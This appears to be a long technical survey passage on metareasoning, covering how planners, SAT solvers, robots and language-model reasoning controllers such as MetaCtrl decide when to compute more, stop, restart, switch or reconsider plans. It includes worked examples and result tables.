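Many game programs choose their simulations with methods designed for a different task, the *bandit problem*, in which a gambler plays several slot machines with unknown payouts and tries to win as much as possible over a long series of pulls. In 2006 Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced UCT, a search method that treats the choice of which move to simulate as a bandit problem. UCT became the core of MoGo, a successful program for the board game Go.

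Hay and colleagues argue that the bandit problem is the wrong model for choosing simulations. A pull on a bad machine costs the gambler money, so good bandit methods rarely try machines that look poor. Simulating a terrible move usually takes no more computation than simulating a good one, and only the move the program finally plays affects the game. Bandit methods therefore explore poor-looking moves too little. They also have no rule for when to stop, because they are designed for an endless series of pulls.

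In a standard bandit problem, the gambler can score each machine using only its own record, and pulling the machine with the highest score is optimal. Hay and colleagues showed that this does not work for choosing computations. In their example, option 1 is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, option 2 is worth either 0.25 or 1.75, and option 3 has a known value. Each uncertain option's two values are equally likely, and finding out its true value subtracts 0.2 from the payoff.

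If option 3 is worth 0, the agent should examine option 1 first, which gives 1.05 on average after costs, compared with 1.01 for starting with option 2. But if option 3 is worth 1, the agent should start with option 2, which gives 1.20 instead of 1.14. Examining option 2 is now more useful because the agent has a good alternative if option 2 turns out badly. If each option's score depended only on that option, changing the value of option 3 could not reverse the order of options 1 and 2.

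Hay and colleagues' own *blinkered* policy looks further ahead than the myopic one by considering any number of future computations that concern the same action, so it would examine the two unknowns in B. On test problems with 25 actions, it did better than every other policy they tried, including a bandit method with a good stopping rule. The myopic policy soon reached states in which no single simulation could change its choice.

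In Go, the program had no prior probabilities, so Hay and colleagues used upper limits on the value of further simulations. The program used these limits to choose which next moves to simulate, and used UCT deeper in the tree. When no further simulation seemed worthwhile, it moved and saved the unused simulations for later turns. On a small 9×9 board with 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games against a version that used only UCT. Saving simulations helped most when the number allowed per move was intermediate. It helped less with very few, because stopping early led to poor moves, and with very many, because the saved ones added little.

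### Learning which computations to run

Computing the optimal policy exactly is impractical for all but small problems. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to select computations*, developed a method that learns an approximate one, called Bayesian metalevel policy search (BMPS). They noticed that the benefit of starting to compute should lie between two quantities that are easier to estimate. It is at least the benefit of running one computation and then acting, which is the myopic estimate, and at most the value of perfect information. BMPS therefore estimates the value of a computation as a weighted sum:

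> value ≈ *w*₁ × (myopic benefit) + *w*₂ × (value of perfect information) + *w*₃ × (value of perfect information about what this computation concerns) − *w*₄ × cost

The first three weights add up to 1. The third term is useful when a problem has many unknowns and the agent will examine only a few of them. The weight on cost is at least 1, because starting one computation often leads to running others.

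For the first of the two unknowns in B, the myopic benefit is 0 and the value of perfect information is 0.25. With *w*₂ = 1 and *w*₄ = 1.5, the sum is 0.25 − 1.5*c*, which is exactly right. In practice, BMPS has to find the weights by trial. It simulates many decisions with one set of weights, measures the average reward after costs, and uses an optimisation method to choose the next set.

Callaway and colleagues first tested BMPS on deciding when to stop gathering evidence for a yes-or-no prediction. It scored at most 5.2% below the optimal policy and on average 20% above the myopic one. They then tested it on choosing among two to five actions and on planning a path through a branching tree of rewards. The scores are average rewards after subtracting a penalty for computation, and the planning scores are per step of the path.

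| Policy | Choosing an action | Planning a path |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.660 | Too slow to compute for the larger trees |
| Blinkered | 0.656 | 0.368 (adapted version) |
| BMPS | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Myopic | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Standard deep reinforcement learning | 0.58 | Not tested |
| As much computation as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

On the two smallest tree sizes, where the optimal policy could be computed, BMPS reached 98.4% of that policy's score. The blinkered policy was slightly better at choosing an action, but it needed adapting for planning because one reward can affect several paths. BMPS also beat the deep-learning method after training on less than a fifth as many simulated decisions, probably because the extra knowledge in its formula left it only a few weights to learn.

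These scores do not include the time it takes to choose each computation. Callaway and colleagues included it in an invented emergency, in which a manager has 24 hours and one supercomputer to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado. The penalty is 1 for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate one that the tornado hits. Each simulation of one city takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours.

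The myopic policy also fails on this problem. At the start, each city has a 10% chance of serious damage. Leaving people there loses 2 points on average and evacuating them loses 1, so the manager should evacuate. One simulation without damage lowers the chance to 5%. Staying then loses 1 point on average, the same as evacuating, so the first simulation gains nothing by itself and the myopic policy would assign it no value. But a second simulation without damage lowers the chance to 3.3%, and staying then loses a third of a point less than evacuating.

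BMPS took between one and three milliseconds to choose a simulation. Even when Callaway and colleagues counted each choice as taking 3.6 seconds, this reduced the number of simulations that fit into the 24 hours by at most one. BMPS made better evacuation decisions than a policy that divided the simulations equally among the cities, at every simulation length they tried, and its advantage was larger with 30 cities than with 10. They did not count training time, and leaving it out is reasonable only if the manager will use the same weights many times. The method also needs an exact model of how each computation changes the agent's beliefs, and the time needed to calculate the value of perfect information exactly grows exponentially with the number of unknowns.

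### Deciding when a neural network should compute more

A language model that writes out its reasoning also has to decide how much computation a question deserves. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, describe a training method called RaM, which De Sabbata and colleagues introduced in 2024. RaM rewards a chain of reasoning for making the right answer more likely and subtracts a price for each token, a word or piece of a word:

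> reward = log *P*(right answer, with the reasoning) − log *P*(right answer, without it) − γ × (number of tokens)

Suppose the penalty γ is 0.005 per token. If reasoning raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 80%, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39, which offsets the penalty for 277 tokens. If the probability rises only from 90% to 95%, the gain offsets the penalty for about 11. Models trained this way wrote shorter reasoning for easy problems and longer reasoning for hard ones. But the formula requires the right answer, so a model can use it only during training. Afterwards, the model has to judge from the question and its reasoning so far whether to continue.

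*DeepJEPA* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same principle to much smaller units of computation. DeepJEPA is a *world model*, a neural network that predicts how a scene will change when a robot acts. In most of the tests, a planner used it to predict the results of 300 action sequences. The planner kept the 30 best, generated new sequences similar to those, and repeated the process 30 times. DeepJEPA predicts the result of each step in every sequence and can then refine that prediction up to three times.

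Jin and colleagues define the value of another update as the expected improvement in the robot's performance minus a penalty for making the update. This definition also relies on the single-step assumption. DeepJEPA cannot calculate this value, because how the robot would have performed with a different prediction is unknown. Instead, it learns to estimate how likely another update is to reduce its prediction error by more than 0.05%, and stops when the likelihood is low enough.

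The table compares DeepJEPA with versions that make a fixed number of updates. Each percentage is the share of 150 attempts in which the simulated robot reached its goal.

| Task | Always 1 update | Always 4 updates | DeepJEPA | DeepJEPA's average number of updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 84.0% | 82.7% | 85.3% | 1.03 |
| Moving one cube | 79.3% | 78.0% | 79.3% | 1.00 |
| Moving two cubes | 72.0% | 72.0% | 74.0% | 1.26 |
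| Moving three cubes | 74.0% | 74.0% | 77.3% | 1.22 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 10.7% | 9.8% | 11.6% | 1.02 |

Always making four updates was never better than making one. The evidence that DeepJEPA does better than a single update is much weaker. Its largest gain, on three cubes, was five more successes in 150 attempts, and its success rate on that task had a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points across three training runs. Jin and colleagues also tried five stopping thresholds on these same tests and chose the best one for each task. With the other four thresholds, DeepJEPA's success rate on three cubes was between 72.7% and 74.7%, about the same as with one update.

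There is better evidence that DeepJEPA makes its extra updates in sensible places. In the block-pushing task, it refined 1.2% of its predictions just before the robot touched the block and 9.0% at contact, when small errors are likely to matter more, even though its training data had no labels for contact. The low average number of updates does not necessarily make planning faster, because the computer processes many predictions together and a few unfinished ones can delay the rest.

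Jin and colleagues also proved a condition under which another update cannot affect the next round of planning. Suppose the worst sequence the planner keeps has a predicted cost of 2.0 and the best one it rejects has a cost of 2.4. If an update changes every cost by less than 0.2, half the gap, the planner will keep the same 30 sequences and generate its next candidates in the same way, even if the predictions become more accurate. DeepJEPA may still make such updates because its training rewards accuracy, and Jin and colleagues suggest training future versions to predict whether an update would change which sequences the planner keeps.

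## Monitoring a computation: when to stop, restart or switch

A running computation produces evidence about its progress. A route planner has a current best route and a record of how quickly that route has been getting shorter. A SAT solver has no partial answer, but its first few thousand steps may indicate whether the run will be short or long. A meta-level can use this evidence to revise its initial choice. It can let the run continue, stop it and use the current answer, restart it, or give the problem to another solver.

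### Anytime algorithms and their profiles

An *anytime algorithm* has an answer ready whenever the system stops it, and the answer tends to improve with time. Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, trace the idea to the 1980s, when Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy chose the name and Eric Horvitz developed essentially the same model as "flexible computation".

One example is anytime weighted A*, which Bhatia, Svegliato and colleagues (2022) describe in *Tuning the Hyperparameters of Anytime Planning*. Ordinary A* search finds a shortest path by always extending the partial path with the lowest *g* + *h*, where *g* is the path's length so far and *h* estimates the distance left to the goal. The weighted version uses *g* + *w* × *h*, with *w* greater than 1. This favours partial paths that seem close to the goal, so the search soon finds a complete path,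 though often not the shortest. It then keeps finding shorter paths until it has the shortest.

To decide how long to run such an algorithm, a system needs a *performance profile*, which describes how the quality of the answer depends on running time. Developers usually build the profile by running the algorithm on many sample problems. The system also needs a function *U*(*q*, *t*) that gives the usefulness of an answer of quality *q* at time *t*. This is often the answer's value minus a penalty for the time taken.

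With both, the system can work out in advance which running time gives the highest average usefulness, and stop the algorithm then. Hansen and Zilberstein call this *fixed allocation*. It works well if the algorithm improves its answers at about the same rate on every problem. If the rate varies, the system can do better by checking progress during the run.

### Stop or continue: a worked example

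Hansen and Zilberstein's method starts from a more detailed profile. For each possible quality of the current answer, a table gives the probability of each possible quality after a further period of computation. Hansen and Zilberstein assume that future progress depends only on the current quality, not on how the algorithm reached it.

In this invented example, the delivery robot has an anytime route planner and may plan at the kerb for up to three minutes. Its first route is long and takes 20 minutes to drive. A medium route takes 19 minutes and a short one takes 12. In each minute of planning, a long route has a 50% chance of becoming a medium one, and a medium route has a 50% chance of becoming a short one.

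The myopic rule compares leaving now with planning for exactly one more minute. Another minute of planning would cut the average drive to 19.5 minutes, for a total of 20.5. Leaving now takes 20, so the robot leaves at once. The rule does not account for a medium route being halfway to a short one, even though it is barely better in itself.

Hansen and Zilberstein instead use *dynamic programming*, which works backwards from the last moment when the robot could still be planning. With one minute left, continuing to plan from a medium route takes 1 + 0.5 × 19 + 0.5 × 12 = 16.5 minutes on average, so the robot should plan. With a long route and one minute left, it should go. With a long route and two minutes left, planning takes 1 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 16.5 = 19.25 minutes on average, so the robot should plan. Each row of the table uses results from the row above it.

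| Planning minutes left | Long route | Medium route | Short route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20, go | 19, go | 12, go |
| 1 | 20, go | 16.5, plan | 12, go |
| 2 | 19.25, plan | 15.25, plan | 12, go |
| 3 | 18.25, plan | 14.63, plan | 12, go |

With this policy, the parcel arrives after 18.25 minutes on average instead of 20. A developer can calculate the whole table in advance, so the robot only has to look up its next decision. The work grows in proportion to the number of time steps and the square of the number of quality levels.

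Hansen and Zilberstein also proved that when checking takes almost no time, the myopic rule is optimal if two conditions hold. The first is that the expected gain from another step never rises as the answer improves, and the second is that the delay from each further step does at least as much harm as the delay from the one before. The example breaks the first condition because a minute of planning shortens the average drive by half a minute if the route is long, but by 3.5 minutes if it is medium.

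### A price for looking

The robot has so far known the quality of its route for free. But a check can take time, for example if the robot has to simulate the drive. Hansen and Zilberstein therefore add a fixed cost *C* for each check. After each one, the meta-level chooses how much longer to run the algorithm (Δ*t*) and whether to act at the end of that period or check again. The value of having an answer of quality *q* at time *t* is the higher of two averages over the possible new qualities *q*′, each with the best choice of Δ*t*:

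> run, then act: average of *U*(*q*′, *t* + Δ*t*)
>
> run, then check: average of *V*(*q*′, *t* + Δ*t*) − *C*

Here *V* is the same value calculated for the later time.

For the robot, checking after one minute is useless because it will keep planning either way, whether the route is long or medium. A check after two minutes can change what it does. If the route is medium, which has a 50% chance, the robot plans for a third minute. Otherwise it leaves. This takes 18.25 minutes on average, plus the time for one check, while planning for the full three minutes without checking takes 18.63. The robot should therefore check once, after two minutes, if a check takes less than about 22 seconds, and otherwise not check at all.

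In practice, a system may be unable to measure the quality of a solution exactly. In the travelling salesman problem, a tour of length 100 might be the best possible for one set of cities and poor for another, and the system cannot compare it with the best length until it has solved the problem. It can instead compare the tour with a lower bound, a length that no tour can beat, but this measures quality accurately only if the bound is close to the best length.

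### Predicting progress from the current run

Building a profile often means solving more than a thousand sample problems, and developers have to rebuild it if they change the algorithm or the kind of problem. Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein (2018), in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, did without one. About every tenth of a second, their method fits a curve to the qualities it has seen so far in the current run:

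> quality at time *x* ≈ θ₁ × arctan(*x* + θ₂) + θ₃

It then extends the curve into the future and calculates how useful the answer would be at each later moment. If no later moment looks better than the present, it stops the algorithm.

On tours of 50 to 90 cities, this method lost 1.1–1.6% of the best achievable usefulness on average, while Hansen and Zilberstein's dynamic programming lost 1.8–3.7%. The difference was larger in a simulation of a robot that could spend longer planning its path to make hitting obstacles less likely. On three maps, this method scored between 87 and 88, and dynamic programming scored between 56 and 79.

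Hansen and Zilberstein proved their policy optimal, but the proof assumes that the profile is correct. As Svegliato and colleagues point out, a profile averages over many problems, rounds quality and time into a few levels, and describes a computer under one load. Their own method, however, uses a curve that levels off only once, so it would probably stop too early on a run that stalls and later improves sharply.

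Some planners provide better evidence than a curve. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, 2015) uses a planner that keeps an upper and a lower bound on the cost of reaching the goal. The meta-level uses changes in these bounds to estimate the gain from another round of planning, and it needs no training data. It looks only one round ahead, but it makes a new estimate at every step, so an agent that has started to act can go back to planning.

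A system can also learn by trial and error when to stop. In *A Model-Free Approach to Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms*, Svegliato, Sharma and Zilberstein (2020) gave a learning program a reward for each step that it let an algorithm continue. The reward was the change in the answer's usefulness, which was negative if the improvement was not worth the time. The reward for stopping was zero, so the rewards added up to the usefulness of the final answer.

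They trained four versions on 5,000 random problems each and compared them with Hansen and Zilberstein's method on tours and factory schedules. The two versions that stored a separate value for every combination of quality and time did worse than that method in 17 of 18 comparisons. The other two used a smooth function, so experience with one combination also informed their estimates for similar ones, and they did better in all 18. On tours of 50 to 90 cities, Hansen and Zilberstein's method lost 9–15% in these tests, far more than in 2018, so results from the two papers are not comparable. Training on 5,000 problems takes at least as much work as building a profile, but the program can keep learning if conditions change.

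### Restarting a run

Some solvers, including SAT solvers, give no answer until they finish. They often make random choices, such as which variable to try first, so two runs on the same problem can take very different amounts of time. In the late 1990s, Carla Gomes, Bart Selman and colleagues showed that the running times of some randomised solvers have *heavy tails*, meaning that extremely long runs are much more common than a bell curve would predict. One bad early choice can commit the solver to a huge part of the search space that contains no solution.

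Suppose that 30% of a solver's runs take 2 seconds and the other 70% take 1,000. If the system lets every run finish, it waits about 701 seconds on average. If it stops each run after 2 seconds and starts again with new random choices, it needs 1/0.3 runs on average, which take about 6.7 seconds. For any cut-off, the average total time is:

> average time per run with the cut-off / probability that a run finishes before the cut-off

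In *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms* (1993), Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proved that repeating the best single cut-off is optimal if the runs are independent and the system can observe only whether a run has finished. To find that cut-off, however, the system must know how the running times are distributed. For a system that knows nothing about them, Luby and colleagues proposed this sequence of cut-offs:

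> 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

After every two runs of one length, the sequence adds a run of twice that length, so in its first 15 runs the solver spends eight units of time on each of the lengths 1, 2, 4 and 8. Whatever the best length is, the solver soon spends a substantial part of its time on runs at least that long. If the best cut-off takes ℓ units of time on average, the sequence takes at most a constant multiple of ℓ log ℓ, and no other method that starts without knowledge can guarantee to improve on this by more than a constant factor. For the invented solver, with a unit of one second, the sequence takes about 13 seconds on average, twice as long as the best cut-off.

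These policies ignore everything about a run except whether it has finished. In *A Bayesian Approach to Tackling Hard Computational Problems* (2001), Horvitz, Kautz and colleagues recorded what a solver did early in each run and trained a statistical model to predict whether the run would be long or short. Their test problems included completing partly filled Latin squares, grids in which no symbol may repeat in a row or column. In *Dynamic Restart Policies* (2002), they used such predictions to control the solver. After a short observation period, the system abandons any run that the model predicts will be long and lets the others continue up to a cut-off.

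Suppose a system uses a model to predict the length of each run of the invented solver from its first half-second, and then stops 80% of the long runs and 10% of the short ones. An average run now takes 1.115 seconds and has a 27% chance of success, so the average total time falls from 6.7 seconds to 4.1. But if the system stopped 60% of the short runs, the average total would rise to 7.4 seconds, which is worse than with the fixed cut-off alone.

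Failed runs are also evidence about the problem. If ten runs in a row have failed, the problem may be one that this solver never solves quickly, and the next run should perhaps be longer. Ruan, Horvitz and Kautz's method for this case (*Restart Policies with Dependence among Runs*, 2002) updates its estimate of the problem's difficulty after each failure and uses dynamic programming to choose the next cut-off.

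### Switching solvers partway through

If restarting does not help, the system can try a different solver. Suppose the current solver has run for 60 seconds and needs about 100 more, while another would take 80 from the beginning. The system should switch, because it cannot recover the 60 seconds and the other solver would finish sooner. If the current solver needed only 70 more seconds, the system should keep running it, even though choosing the other solver at the start would have been faster.

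Switching is more attractive if the second solver can use the first one's work. It can usually use a complete answer. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, it can try to improve the first solver's tour, or discard any partial tour that is already longer. Facts that a solver has proved about the problem also remain true, so many modern SAT solvers keep the clauses they have learned when they restart. The rest of a search, such as its list of unfinished paths, is often useless to a solver that works differently.

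Keeping earlier work does not always help, even when the solver stays the same. When a weighted search has found one route and lowers its weight to look for a better one, it can reuse the earlier search or begin again from the starting point. Thayer and Ruml (2010), in *Anytime Heuristic Search*, compared both options with continuing at the original weight and found that reusing and repairing the earlier search worked best overall. But Richter, Thayer and Ruml found in the same year that restarting can do better on some planning problems. A mistake near the start of the search can fill the list of unfinished paths with poor candidates, and a search that keeps the list has to work through them.

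A system can also change a solver's settings without abandoning its search. In an example from Bhatia and colleagues, anytime weighted A* finds better routes with a weight of 2.0 early on but with a weight of 1.5 later. At each step, their controller either stops the search or sets the weight and continues. It learns from practice runs to base these decisions on the quality of the current route, the time so far and other measurements, such as how busy the processor is.

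Sometimes the best decision is to abandon a computation. Hansen and Cohen (1992), in *Monitoring Tasks with Deadlines*, note that some real-time operating systems abort a task when they detect that it will miss its deadline, which frees the processor for other work. Designers often set such rules by hand. Phoenix, a planner for fighting simulated forest fires, used rules developed by trial and error.

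### Controlling a language model's reasoning

A reasoning model can reach the right answer and then use thousands of tokens checking it, or change it to a wrong one. Yet *Toward Artificial Metacognition* (Shakarian, 2026) found that AI researchers have worked much more on detecting a model's errors than on deciding how much computation it should use.

One system that Shakarian describes translates mathematical problems into equations and calls a stronger language model when its rules detect a likely error. Only 48.8% of its alarms were correct, but it still solved 87.7% of the problems. False alarms do little harm here because each one only triggers an unnecessary call to the stronger model. A false signal to stop is worse because it can make a wrong answer final.

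Several methods stop a model's reasoning when a fixed signal appears. Dynasor prompts the model for an answer at regular intervals and stops when successive answers agree. DEER prompts for an answer at points where the reasoning changes direction and stops when the model is confident enough in it. ASAG combines confidence with a measure of attention, the mechanism by which the model weighs earlier parts of the text. A person has to choose these signals and their thresholds in advance, and a model can give consistent or confident answers that are wrong.

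Wen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCtrl*, replaced the fixed signal with a second language model that learns when to intervene. This controller has 4 billion parameters. It reads the problem and the reasoning so far whenever the reasoning model ends a paragraph, then chooses one of four orders:

- *Continue* adds nothing.
- *Fast-think* adds a sentence that asks for only the essential steps.
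- *Skip-think* asks the model to move to the answer with as little reasoning as possible.
- *Stop-think* tells the model that it has reasoned enough and should state its conclusion.

The controller never suggests how to solve the problem. Wen and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning on 7,500 mathematical problems, leaving the reasoning model unchanged. They generated eight attempts at each problem. A wrong answer scored −1 whatever its length, so the controller could not gain by ending the reasoning early with a wrong answer. A right answer scored 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.5, which was larger the shorter the answer was compared with the other right answers. If three attempts were right and used 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, they scored 1.5, 1.25 and 1.

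Training made the controller intervene much less. On the hardest problems in the MATH-500 benchmark, it chose *continue* in 0.6% of its decisions before training and 77.2% afterwards. Being good at solving problems does not seem to be enough to make a model a good controller. Wen and colleagues tried five general-purpose models as controllers, including GPT-5.6-Luna and GLM-5.2, and the reasoning model scored lower on MATH-500 with each of them than with no controller.

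Wen and colleagues tested MetaCtrl on five mathematics benchmarks, one science benchmark and one programming benchmark. The table gives averages over three of the mathematics benchmarks (MATH-500, AIME 2024 and OlympiadBench) and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The controller had not trained with either of these reasoning models.

| Method | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B | Tokens saved, Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Tokens saved, Qwen3-14B |
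|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controller | 67.0% | – | 71.0% | – |
| Dynasor | 67.5% | 24% | 71.6% | 14% |
| DEER | 68.0% | 32% | 72.7% | 25% |
| ASAG | 69.9% | 31% | 74.0% | 27% |
| MetaCtrl | 70.5% | 50% | 74.1% | 54% |

MetaCtrl uses fewer tokens than ASAG but is no more accurate. The comparison is indirect, because Wen and colleagues took the results for the three fixed-signal methods from an earlier paper and matched its settings. But the savings are large, even counting the controller's own work. With both models on one graphics processor, the average time for a GPQA question fell from 81 seconds to 22 for Qwen3-8B. On the programming benchmark, MetaCtrl saved about a third of the tokens for both Qwen3 models and raised accuracy by 0.3 and 2.1 percentage points.

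The evidence that MetaCtrl improves accuracy is weaker. With the 7-billion-parameter model used in training, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 50.0% to 56.7%, a gain of only two problems out of 30. Wen and colleagues also tried eight variants of MetaCtrl, with changes such as different rewards or a smaller controller. All eight scored below the uncontrolled model on AIME, between 22.7% and 44.0%. With a 32-billion-parameter model, MetaCtrl used 46% fewer tokens, but average accuracy fell from 62.3% to 62.1%.

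The fixed signals fail in a different way, because checking them can use more tokens than stopping early saves. On AIME, Dynasor made Qwen3-14B use 6% more tokens than it did with no controller, with no gain in accuracy. A method that waits for answers to agree saves little if the answers keep changing, and prompting the model for them also uses tokens. MetaCtrl can shorten the reasoning before the model has settled on an answer, but it has no instruction for abandoning a bad approach and starting again. When Wen and colleagues added an instruction to check the work, accuracy fell on all five benchmarks they tried. MetaCtrl also cannot pass a problem to another model. Wen and colleagues propose adding this next, so that a small model does the routine reasoning and the controller calls a stronger one when the small model struggles.

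## Revising a plan while the world changes

A SAT formula stays the same while a solver works on it, but a town can change while the delivery robot is crossing it. The robot set off on the shortest route, and ten minutes later a closed road made that route useless. An agent in a changing world has to decide when to check whether its plan still makes sense. If it never checks, it may keep following a plan that can no longer succeed, but if it rethinks everything after each change, it may never get anything done, and the world may change again while it is thinking.

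### A filter for new options

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, argued that an agent can save a lot of thinking by sticking to its plans. They designed a *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) architecture, which keeps separate records of what the agent believes, what it wants and what it has decided to do. Someone who has decided to read a certain book today only has to choose between the library and the bookshop, instead of comparing every way of spending the day. They can also ignore anything that would leave no time for either. A plan can limit deliberation like this only if it is fairly stable. It should also be incomplete, because the agent can't foresee everything and details settled far in advance are often wasted. For example, someone who goes to the bookshop can leave the choice of how to pay until they reach the till.

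In this architecture, a *compatibility filter* compares each new option with the agent's existing plans. If the option fits, the agent weighs it against any alternatives. If it conflicts with a plan, the agent drops it, unless it triggers the *filter override*, a set of conditions under which the agent will reopen a plan. Suppose someone asks the delivery robot, halfway through a trip, to collect a second parcel. The detour would make the first parcel late, so the filter blocks the request. But if the override covers urgent medicine and the second parcel contains some, the robot compares the two jobs and may still decide to finish the first.

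If the override is too sensitive, the robot deliberates about requests that it then refuses, and if it is not sensitive enough, the robot misses requests that it would have accepted. Missing such a request is not always a mistake, because a better plan may not be worth the time needed to find it. The filter also has to use much less computation than deliberation, or it saves nothing. Bratman and colleagues suggested that it could just check whether two activities overlap in time or place. They accepted that such a simple filter would sometimes block a compatible option or let through an incompatible one.

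### Bold and cautious agents

In *Introducing The Tileworld*, Pollack and Ringuette (1990) expected that how sensitive an agent should be to changes in the world would depend on its environment, and they built a simulation to test this. In Tileworld, a robot moves around a grid and scores points by filling holes, which appear and disappear unpredictably. Experimenters can adjust both how the robot reasons and how the world behaves.

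In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified Tileworld to compare *bold* agents, which finished their current plan before reconsidering, with *cautious* agents, which reconsidered at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones spent time rethinking plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents did better because they gave up sooner on holes that had disappeared and could turn to new ones.

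An invented example shows why the order reverses. The delivery robot is on a ten-minute drive to collect a parcel that another robot may take first. Checking whether the parcel is still there takes six seconds. The table gives the average time the robot loses to checks and to driving towards a parcel that has gone.

| Chance each minute that the parcel goes | Never check | Check once, after five minutes | Check every minute |
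|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26 seconds | 18 seconds | 52 seconds |
| 10% | 209 seconds | 92 seconds | 37 seconds |

The bold robot does better than the cautious one at 1% and much worse at 10%. At 1%, a robot that checks once, halfway through, does better than both.

An agent can also be selectively cautious. *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (2011) describes a method for Soar that tracks the facts each subtask's reasoning depends on. When one of those facts changes, the agent reconsiders the subtask. Agents using this method did better than less cautious ones in a rapidly changing flight simulation. But the method detects only that a fact has changed, not whether the change makes the subtask a bad idea.

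A designer who fixes an agent's boldness in advance has to know how fast the world will change. Martijn Schut and Michael Wooldridge instead let the agent decide when to reconsider as it goes along. Ideally, it would deliberate exactly when deliberation would change its intentions, but it cannot know this beforehand, so it has to compare the expected value of deliberating with that of acting. *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2001) reviewed Russell and Wefald's general method for making this comparison at each moment.

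In a simple version of the rule for the parcel example, the robot checks whenever the probability that the parcel has gone, multiplied by the driving time a check would then save, is more than six seconds. If the parcel has a 1% chance of going each minute, a check after one minute would save 1% of nine minutes, or 5.4 seconds, on average, which is not enough. A check after two minutes would save about 9.6 seconds, so the robot checks then, again after four minutes, and not after that. It loses 22 seconds on average, less than the bold or the cautious robot but more than the robot that checks once after five minutes. The rule compares checking now with not checking, and leaves out the option of checking later, when the parcel is more likely to have gone.

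### Thinking as an action

The delivery robot loses only time by checking, but a pause can have other consequences. Lin and colleagues, whose stopping rule uses the changing bounds of a planner, give the example of a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. Longer planning leads to a better decision, but it uses power, and the storm may arrive before the rover has taken shelter. A drone that pauses to plan must either use energy to stay in place or drift with the wind.

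Lin and colleagues therefore treat thinking as one of the agent's actions. They call it NOP, for "no operation", and it has its own cost and effects in each state of the world. The original problem is a Markov decision process, and the metareasoning problem is a second one built on top of it. Each state of the second process is a pair (*s*, χ), where *s* is the state of the world and χ is the complete internal state of the planner. The agent always has two choices:

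> act: take the action that the planner currently recommends, which changes *s* but not χ
>
> think: take NOP, which moves the planner from χ to χ′ and may also change *s*

If *Q* is the expected total cost of reaching the goal after a given choice, the value of thinking is:

> value of thinking = *Q*(act) − *Q*(think)

The agent should think whenever this value is positive. Because *Q* includes the costs of both thinking and acting, the formula applies to both a rover that loses power and a drone that drifts.

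Lin and colleagues proved that solving the second process takes at most polynomially longer than running the planner on the original problem, but they concluded that it is still impractical. Such metareasoning takes appreciably longer than solving the original problem, so the agent would have to decide how much time to give it, which is another metareasoning problem, and so on without end. Their proof also runs the planner until it finishes to list all its internal states, and by then there is no planning left to control. If the agent does not know in advance how the planner will progress, it has to learn this by trial and error, which is harder still.

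Their practical method looks only one round ahead and assumes that this round will lower the planner's upper bounds on cost by no more than the last round did. They tested it on a 100 × 100 grid with strong winds, averaging 1,000 runs for each setting. In the simplest world, the agent stayed where it was while thinking. The method did better than both planning for a fixed number of rounds at the start and planning with a fixed probability at each step, even when they chose the number or probability after seeing which worked best. In another world, thinking and acting both had about ten times the cost at the starting point as elsewhere, and the agent moved away before planning further.

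The method did much worse in a world where the wind blew the agent away from the goal whenever it stopped to think. The agent sometimes drifted into an unfamiliar place where it had no record of the planner's progress, so it had to think there and drifted again. Planning only at the start, for one to three rounds, was close to optimal. When Lin and colleagues added a favourable wind along the northern edge, which gave the agent another way back, their method did much better.

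The method did best in worlds where the agent's initial policy left a lot of room for improvement. The initial policy's cost there was about 9 to 11 times that of the optimal policy, compared with 3.8 times in the world where drifting was so dangerous. Looking several rounds ahead should in principle have helped, but it made performance worse in the experiments because prediction errors accumulated.

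### Committing to part of a plan

Lin and colleagues' agent either thinks or acts, but many robots can plan their next move while carrying out the current one. In *Metareasoning for Concurrent Planning and Execution*, O'Ceallaigh and Ruml (2015) studied how such a robot should decide whether to stand still and think for longer, and how many steps of its unfinished plan to commit to when it does move. Some earlier algorithms always committed to one step, and others always committed to the whole path as far as they had searched.

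Their program estimates the total cost of each possible next move and how far each estimate could be wrong. It represents this uncertainty as a bell curve. If the curves for two moves overlap a lot, further search could easily reverse their order. The program calculates the average saving from such reversals, and the robot stands still only if the saving is greater than the length of the pause:

> pause if expected saving from more search > duration of the pause

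To decide how far to commit, the program applies a similar test at points along the planned path. It stops at the first point where more search seems worthwhile and commits the robot only to the steps before that point. It skips points with no real alternative, such as those where another turn would only lead to the same place by a longer route.

O'Ceallaigh and Ruml first tried this on four small maps. The table gives the total time, in moves, from the start of planning to arrival. A* finishes planning before it moves, while the other programs search a little at a time.

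| Map | A* | Always commits to the whole partial path | Can also pause | Can also commit to less | Can do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested dead ends | 166 | 5,322 | 970 | 4,238 | 241 |
| One long wall | 102 | 717 | 101 | 441 | 140 |
| Small scattered obstacles | 29,578 | 2,997 | 2,997 | 2,997 | 2,997 |
| Winding path with a quicker way round | 177 | 638 | 161 | 4,794 | 161 |

Pausing helped on the three maps where the obvious direction was misleading. Among the scattered obstacles, where almost any route works, the robot hardly paused, while A* took as long as 27,180 moves would take to find the best route. Shorter commitments were less reliable and made the robot far slower on the winding path, but they helped on the nested dead ends when the robot could also pause.

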